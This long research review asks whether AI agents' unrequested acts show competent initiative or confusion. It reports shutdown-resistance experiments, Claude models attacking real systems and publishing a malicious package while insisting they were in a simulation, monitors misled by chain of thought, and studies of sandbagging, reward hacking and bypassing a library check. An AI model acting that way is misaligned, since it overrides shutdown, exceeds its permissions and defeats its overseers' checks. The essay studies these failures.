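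The narrow kind was already what worried Habryka. He argued that a model only has to think harder to see that the same subgoals help with a wider range of tasks, and that it does not need a lasting goal of its own because it can work this out afresh in every session. Nanda replied that this was a reason to have expected such reasoning all along, not new evidence of self-preservation from Palisade. He accepted that the experiment could be evidence for someone who had doubted that models would realise which subgoals their goals imply.

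They also disagreed about what would make such a model dangerous. Nanda was much less worried about a model if people could set its goals and limits in plain language for each session. He compared a model that adopts the goal it is given to a powerful and dangerous tool, and a model that has its own goal across sessions to a dangerous agent. Habryka thought the risk was about the same either way.

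Habryka has the better argument about what the rewording shows. Suppose one model has worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and another has misunderstood what the user wants. A clear statement that shutdown comes first should make both comply, so the models' compliance does little to distinguish the two explanations. It does help rule out a model determined to survive whatever its instructions say, which is what Nanda and Rajamanoharan set out to test. The narrow reasoning Nanda describes is itself a form of planning, so he and Habryka differ little on what happened in the experiment. They disagree mainly about future systems.

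### Palisade's reply

In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish says the DeepMind team tested the wrong pair of explanations. He says the team compared a drive to survive with confusion over conflicting instructions, but Palisade originally hypothesised that the main cause was a drive to complete tasks, which models acquire when developers train them to work hard at difficult problems. He accepts that conflicting instructions played a part, and that there may be some survival motive too, but he does not think current models consistently want to survive.

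Ladish also says that Palisade tried DeepMind's exact wording on all its models and that some still resisted shutdown some of the time, but he gives no rates in the interview. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own environment and found that they worked less well than its own wording.

An independent check supports DeepMind's finding for at least one model. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, with an instruction in the system prompt to allow shutdown. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions closely based on DeepMind's, it never interfered in another 100 runs. But DeepMind tested only three models, and they did not include Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most often in Thorstad's figures. The most likely explanation for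 the disagreement is that DeepMind's wording works on the models DeepMind tested and slightly less well on some others.

A drive to complete tasks is hard to distinguish from confusion about priorities, because both predict that models will resist more when a task is unfinished and less when the instructions are clearer. But only the drive predicts that a model will still resist when it knows which instruction comes first. Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is some evidence for the drive, because Palisade had by then told the model that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work, which should have been enough guidance for a model that was only confused.

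### Confused about priorities, but competent

Both sides accept that the models noticed the conflict and reasoned about it. According to Google DeepMind, capable models saw that complying with the shutdown would stop them from finishing the maths, and were unsure which the user cared about more. Ladish's explanation also depends on models recognising an obstacle to the task and acting to remove it. Neither side thinks the models were acting randomly, as in the move that may have unsettled Kasparov.

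This makes "confused" a misleading word for what happened. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that "the model is just confused", but his own comparison describes a fairly competent system. He imagined leaving a coding agent working on his laptop and telling it to let the machine update overnight. The agent is ten minutes from finishing when the update is about to start, so it postpones the update for half an hour. Nanda said he would have wanted this. The agent understood the update, how much time it needed and the effect of an interruption. It had to guess only its user's priorities, because models are given the words of an instruction but not the intention behind them.

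People make the same kind of guess. Suppose a house-sitter has agreed to stop the pipes from freezing and to let the gas engineer do whatever he needs to. If the engineer wants to turn off the boiler on the coldest night of the year, she may argue with him. She might be wrong about what the owners would prefer, but she would still understand what a boiler is for. Incompetence would look more like Sakana's research program filling its storage with needless saves.

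A model can be competent in this sense and still show bad judgement. In Palisade's experiment, wrongly allowing the shutdown would lose somebody the answers to a few easy sums, while wrongly preventing it would override a person's decision to turn a machine off. The second mistake is worse, so a model that cannot tell which instruction matters more has a good reason to let the shutdown happen. The models that interfered had understood the conflict but handled their uncertainty badly, and a thoughtful person would probably have done better.

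None of this measures how general the models are. The models learned from the notice exactly what would stop them and when, much as models did from the emails in the blackmail scenario. They only had to connect the shutdown with the unfinished problems and then use ordinary computing skills, which programming tests measure more directly. Resistance also did not correspond to ability once Palisade had asked the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 resisted in none of those runs and Grok 4 in 72%, although Thorstad counts both among the three most capable models in the study. That gap is almost no evidence of which model was closer to AGI.

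### Tests with clearer rules

Later researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity from the start. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to submit its analyses before its machine is shut down. It can follow the official procedure and ask for an extension, or take the shortcut and interfere with the shutdown. The researchers made eight versions of each task, varying, for example, how clearly the rules forbade the shortcut and whether the official procedure worked.

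The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. The total covers all eight versions, including two in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The rate increased most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut could complete the task. Making the rules vague had a smaller effect. This supports the view that models respond to what an action would achieve, and that unclear instructions are only part of the explanation. But even when the official procedure was blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in most runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behaviour does not necessarily result from strategic planning against human interests.

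*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of shutdown, inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and recorded how each of seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in conversations with real developers. This resistance was milder than the kind Palisade studied. Most of the models that failed to stop on the first two sets continued with the task, while in the developer conversations they more often asked to postpone the shutdown or refused it.

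Some models confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and carried on anyway. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then asked for a delay because it had completed a fix but not yet submitted it. This is almost exactly Nanda's example of the postponed update, except that the operator had asked for an immediate stop. Kimi was also ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, which limits how much text a model can process. It seems to have misread this order as a deadline, and decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

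The researchers also ran the tests without a signature check, so the request arrived as plain text from an unknown source. In a separate experiment, they hid a stop request in the files and data that an agent reads while working. An agent should ignore such a request, since anyone might have put it there. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped at a hidden request |
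|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance was probably caution about where requests to stop came from. Without the signature check, it looks like one of the more resistant models, but it stopped every time once it could check who was asking, and it ignored all but one of the hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like one of the most obedient models without the check, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, so at least some of its obedience came from a readiness to stop no matter who asked.

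Qwen's behaviour is harder to excuse. Qwen, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, had the highest failure rate even with the check available. It often called the request suspicious, but Biyani and colleagues found that few of the responses expressing such doubts used the check. Fable and Qwen could both doubt a message, but Fable was far better at settling the doubt. That is the more impressive ability, and an observer who saw only that both models kept working after a request to stop would have missed it.

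## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows why it acted

Google DeepMind's account of shutdown resistance relied partly on what Gemini wrote before it acted. Researchers could tell initiative from confusion by reading a model's chain of thought, or its answers to later questions, if these reliably gave the model's reasons. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026 and changed its conclusion six weeks later.

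### Anthropic's two diagnoses

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks largely to a "false belief" that everything the model could reach was part of the exercise. The company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend.

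This sympathetic version of the confusion reading rested mainly on the models' own words. Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems it had reached gave the year as 2026. The July explanation was reasonable, because a model trained on older text could easily mistake the current date for a fake one.

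By 9 September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and studied the first three more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The company also admitted that it had relied on Claude's stated beliefs to make overly strong claims about what Claude actually believed.

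### The experiments that changed the diagnosis

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each result from the model's tools to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident itself, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

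This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The original model had been told it had no internet access, which gave it a good reason to doubt that it had reached the real internet, but the copies had not read that instruction. The researchers also asked the copies directly about a question that the original model often ignored. Even so, a model that weighed the evidence fairly should have become less confident that it was in a simulation as signs of the real internet accumulated, and Mythos 5 became more confident. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

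In one experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, whether the added evidence pointed to the real internet, pointed to a simulation, or was absent. If the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

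The belief did matter in more extreme cases. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started, which requires less calculation than deciding to ignore the rules.

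Replays are also limited because they begin with a model that is already well into its plan, and another AI has to invent the results of any further actions. Comparisons between replays are more reliable than any single percentage because these problems affect them all.

### When the stated reason holds up

The same method largely supported the stated reasoning of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had made it part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour, as expected if it already accepted this. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero.

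So Opus seems to have acted on roughly the reason it gave, although it had hardly examined it. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, Opus conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The third model, an unreleased research model, had looked best in July because it stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model realised this, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, and a report of that run alone would have made the model seem more likely to stop than it was.

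This model's written reasoning influenced what it did next. It backed off in every replay when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, and in none when they started it with a statement that the setting was simulated. A chain of thought can therefore affect an action even if the model reached its conclusion in a biased way.

### False beliefs that serve the task

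These results undermine a simple choice between initiative and confusion, because a system's goal can cause it to misjudge its situation. Suppose a builder who is behind schedule persuades himself that a wall is not holding anything up. He knows how to check a wall and would probably have judged this one correctly if he had not been in a hurry to remove it, so calling him confused leaves out the main reason for his mistake.

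The research model could not finish its assigned task because its original target had shut down. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In replays where researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, the model interpreted the evidence correctly and left the real systems alone, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When the researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, it used that option every time, within four turns of losing its target. The model's tendency to keep pursuing the task, with no acceptable way to stop, seems to have contributed to the mistake.

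The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 after a separate incident in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether this maintainer was real and counted the clearly invalid arguments in their answers. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

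Every invalid argument they recorded favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They take this as a sign of "motivated reasoning", most likely driven by the task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments are mainly needed to defend false conclusions. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

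Training probably contributed as well. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains Claude are simulations, and the company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Anthropic found no single root cause. However, a version of the model that received more training on things like when to give up scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A habit learned in training and a drive to finish the task could easily reinforce each other.

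Gemini's suspicion in the shutdown experiment that the notice was part of a puzzle may be worth re-examining for the same reason. It was plausible, but it was also convenient, because the model had not finished its maths.

METR is independently investigating the four Claude incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended. It appears to have published no findings from the investigation by early December. Its 5 November report on Anthropic concerned how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. The UK institute's study is the closest thing to an outside check so far, though it covers a different incident and its researchers worked closely with Anthropic.

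### Asking a model about itself

Researchers who distrust what a model wrote during a task could question it separately about its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues tried this with Mythos 5. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample when left to continue the task. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

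The answers also depend on the apparent audience. In Anthropic's study, 13% of Mythos 5's answers to an ordinary question acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27% when the researchers described the exchange as a private note. When the model acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it fell back on insisting that everything was simulated in 56% of cases.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked more generally whether a model's description of its behaviour is really about that model. They measured how twelve models behaved on nine sets of tests. In one set, for example, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the models to predict such rates and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean the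 predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not track it at all.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
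| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | None from the model itself | 0.53 |

Models given only a description could barely predict their own behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but predictions about AI agents in general were just as accurate (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance). Each model's predictions also matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned shared patterns of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them, and use these patterns to answer questions about themselves.

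Asking about the model itself consistently made the answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised but not at other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

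The study is good evidence that a model's claim that it would never do something shouldn't reassure us. It applies less directly to a model's explanation of something it has just done. A person may have no idea how often they interrupt others and still know why they interrupted someone a moment ago. The study also used public test questions, which differ greatly from a long task in which an agent gets stuck.

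### What written reasoning is still good for

Chain of thought remains one of the most useful sources of evidence about why a model acted. Järviniemi and colleagues write that it was crucial to understanding their incident, even though they could not verify it. Anthropic's researchers trust it, along with answers to follow-up questions, more than replays or readings of internal activity, mainly because they have more experience interpreting it.

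A chain of thought can show what a model noticed, and when. A record of Mythos 5's actions alone would not reveal that it had recognised the danger of publishing the package and then dismissed it within two steps. That admission made the task harder to justify, so it is probably more trustworthy than the many later lines about a simulation, which helped to justify the task. Written reasoning also gives researchers a specific claim to test. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was part of the exercise, so researchers could change the evidence about permission and see whether its behaviour changed.

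Omissions from a model's stated reasoning are harder to interpret. In the UK institute's replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may not have considered such harm, or may have done so without writing it down.

Written reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that checks completed runs for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean the activity was allowed. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it caused. Reviewing the actions both with and without the reasoning would guard against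 both problems.

### Reading internal activity

Researchers use interpretability tools to study what a neural network represents internally, without relying on what it writes. Anthropic used one that translates a model's internal activity into short passages of ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing nearby to suggest doubt.

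If the translations are accurate, the model had some internal representation of the truth that its stated reasoning left out. That would make it less likely that the model was honestly mistaken, although Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The translation tool can also produce false translations. Some translations described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the tool may only have been summarising that text. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that agrees with the other evidence.

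Such tools will matter more if models write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

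Nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs, so a translation of its internal activity is hard to check. Researchers can get firmer evidence by altering that activity and watching what the model does. When they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose.

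## Experiments that would tell competent initiative from confusion

Researchers can also keep the model the same, change the task, and see whether the behaviour changes. The unrequested act should occur at different rates depending on whether it comes from initiative or confusion.

| Change to the task | If the system chose a useful step | If it repeated a pattern or misread its situation |
|---|---|---|
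| Reword the instructions but keep their meaning | About as common as before | May become much more or less common |
| Change the names and story details | About as common as before | Rarer, if those details had called up a familiar story |
| Remove the obstacle that the act got round | Rare, because the system no longer needs it | Often continues |
| Move the task to an unfamiliar setting | The system finds a different step that suits the new setting | It repeats the old step where it does not fit, or does nothing |
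| Make the act useless for the task | The system stops, or tries something else | Continues much as before |

Rewording a prompt is less informative when the new wording also specifies which instruction takes priority. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown after Google DeepMind clarified its instructions, but a system that had resisted as part of a plan and one that had resisted out of confusion would both have complied.

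A system that has misread a single instruction may also pass most of these tests. If it misreads a request as an order to finish the work by any means, it will still remove obstacles sensibly and stop when there are none. Researchers therefore have to check separately how the system interpreted its instructions.

### Clever Hans and the signing apes

Psychologists learned the value of such controls from animals that seemed cleverer than they were. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans astonished crowds by stamping out the answers to sums, but his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out at the right moment. An obvious control is to use a questioner who does not know the answer, since a horse that can add will still get it right.

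In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. To tell which, the Gardners would have needed to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but researchers at the time mostly wrote down the most impressive moments.

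Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted what Nim signed. The trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs long and began "Give orange me give eat orange". Nim had probably learned that signing for long enough brought food. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

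### Lessons for research on AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" has repeated many of these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the evidence is too weak to support strong claims that AI systems do or do not scheme.

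Much of that evidence is anecdotal. According to one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for GPT-4, which could not browse the web.

Many studies also lack proper controls. In research on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did so, which may show only that they follow instructions. In its chess experiment, Palisade counted unexpected moves as hacking, though these might simply have been bad ones. But Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

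Summerfield and colleagues criticise weak theory in the field, saying that researchers rarely specify what would count as scheming and what would count as ordinary behaviour. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, nobody will be alarmed if it wavers between them. Yet they consider this formally equivalent to many reported results, including some on shutdown. The comparison works for the choice between two goals, but it leaves out that a model has to find a way to interfere with a shutdown, whereas recommending a dessert takes no planning.

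Summerfield and colleagues also object to language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. One study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a neural network may sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Later evidence partly answers this objection, since suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test changed how it behaved.

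Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has defended the company's blackmail experiments as an "existence proof". He argues that Anthropic had worked hard to train out such behaviour, so producing it even in an unrealistic scenario revealed a failure of training. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the UK institute, accepts this but adds that such a failure can have many causes. The blackmail results do not show whether the models misbehaved because they had worked out what would serve their goals or for another reason, such as role-play. To find out, researchers need to compare how models behave under different conditions.

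### Making the act useless

The UK institute ran such comparisons in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), using 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. The researchers published their main questions and planned analysis beforehand. Each scenario gave the model a chance to act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

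The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six of them, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, were not strategic. They measured each feature's effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of misbehaviour doubled, as when its rate rises from 33% to 50%.

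Whether the act would achieve its purpose made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models, and that more prominent parts of the story mattered more. This favours the confusion reading. However, the scenarios often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs and were subtler about whether the act would work, so the models may have missed that information. In the mislabelling experiment, where researchers stated the consequences outright, Claude models responded to them strongly.

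Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the strategic ones were not clearly more important in more capable models. *Model Incrimination*, a study of why models misbehave, found a different pattern for reward hacking, which was strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones. Both findings could be right, because the studies covered different behaviour.

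Järviniemi and colleagues also tried to avoid what they call circular analysis. If researchers keep adjusting a story about a threatened AI until the model misbehaves, almost any further change will probably reduce the misbehaviour, because they chose that version for producing it. Researchers who then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour may therefore be wrong to conclude that the threat caused it. To limit this problem, the team adjusted its scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

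### Making the obstacle smaller

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post about investigating alarming incidents, describes an experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking. Its developers instructed it to add an automatic check to a software library and save the work, but the many errors already in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by getting round the check instead of fixing the errors.

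As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate at which the model did this fell smoothly. When they described the situation and asked what to do, the model never said that the errors should stay. It seems to have understood the job and avoided the tedious part. The behaviour was therefore purposeful, though few people would call it initiative. The researchers found no sign that the model tried to hide it.

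### Measuring whether a system uses its abilities

A system may fail to take a useful step because it can't, or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

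A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of its measuring ability would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

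The researchers estimated the best possible score by testing each ability separately. For the tower task, they first asked the model only to estimate a block's height from imprecise measurements, which it could repeat. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks it believed were tallest.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

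- building the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
- building those two towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong;
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

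The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait. But the tasks are very similar, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Applying it to initiative would require tasks where success depends on an unrequested step, and a separate test of each ability the step needs. An agent that can spot a data error and write a clear email when asked, but never combines the two without being asked, would score low.

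### Measuring whether errors are consistent

If an agent keeps doing the same unwanted thing, it may be pursuing a purpose. If it does something different each time, a purpose is less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error in two:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its results spread around their average. Incoherence is variance as a share of total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose a user asks two agents to free exactly 10 GB of disk space, and each does the job twice. The first agent deletes too much both times, freeing 12 GB and 16 GB. Its average is 14, so its bias is 4 and its squared bias is 16. Each result is 2 away from the average, so its variance is 4 and its incoherence is 4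 ÷ 20, or 20%. The second agent is erratic, freeing 6 GB and 16 GB. Its average is 11, so its squared bias is only 1, but its variance is 25, which makes its incoherence 25 ÷ 26, or about 96%.

Real estimates need far more than two runs. Hägele and colleagues generally used at least 30 runs per question, with versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question.

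Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

They make an exception for faulty rewards. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. This exception matters because many of the best-known incidents involve reward hacking, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents pursued the scorer for days.

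Consistency is also different from competence. A model that mentions goblins in every answer is consistent without having any purpose. A good planner may reach the same result by a different route each time, so its actions will look incoherent even though its results are consistent. High incoherence in results is therefore stronger evidence against a stable purpose than low incoherence is for one.

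### Departures from prediction, and their causes

People on AI forums have suggested a more demanding test for language models. When a model writes "I want money", that is little evidence of agency, because a good text predictor will write it whenever a character would. A real agent would depart from good prediction in ways that consistently serve one goal. For example, prediction alone would poorly explain a model whose unlikely continuations of a recipe, a contract and a news story all helped the same company.

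One reply is that a predictor can still be dangerous if the character it predicts has goals and the model can act on them. The test is also hard to apply to finished assistants, because post-training moves them away from pure prediction. Researchers would have to compare the finished model with its pretrained version and look for a goal that the developers had not trained into it.

This requires access to a model's training, which outsiders rarely have. On 28 July, METR (2026) proposed independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators should find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that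 data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Such a search would help show whether an agent improvised an act or repeated one that training had often rewarded. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not include such a search.

### A worked example

Suppose a charity asks an agent to tidy a dataset of river pollution readings by correcting the date formats and removing duplicates. The agent notices that one station's readings have been a thousand times too high since March, apparently because someone changed the units. It finishes tidying, then reports the error by email to the government agency that publishes the data.

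The agent may have understood that the mistake began at the agency and would mislead other people. But the file contains a note, "Please report errors to this address", and the agent may have obeyed it as it would an instruction from the user. It may also have learned in training to send a report whenever it sees something wrong.

To tell competent initiative from confusion, researchers need the full record of the run and a copy of the files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reports based on public data leave out things like the agent's chain of thought. The researchers should also send all outgoing email to a dummy server, so that the agency does not receive hundreds of complaints.

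They first repeat the original task 200 times, not counting the run that first caught their attention. Suppose the agent emails the agency in 80 of them (40%). They then run each variant 200 times, for 1,600 runs in all. The percentages below are invented to show what they should expect under each reading.

| Variant | Pattern favouring initiative | Pattern favouring confusion |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in different words | About 40% | Anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on the wording |
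| A different river, agency and country | About 40% | Well below 40% |
| No error in the data | Almost no emails | Frequent emails about harmless oddities |
| A note says the agency has already corrected the error | Almost no emails | About 40% |
| The charity caused the error when it combined two files | The agent tells the charity | About 40% still email the agency |
| No contact address in the file | Perhaps 25%, after the agent looks up the address | Almost no emails |
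| A museum catalogue in which every violin is 35 metres long | About 40% email the museum | Almost no emails, or emails to the wrong body |

With 200 runs of each version, the researchers have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 27% in how often the agent sends the email. Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes far more runs. If the agent sent the email in only 1% of runs, they would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%.

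The most informative variant is probably the one in which the charity caused the error. The data look as wrong as before, so an agent that has only learned to report errors will probably still write to the agency, but one that understands the situation will see that the agency has nothing to correct.

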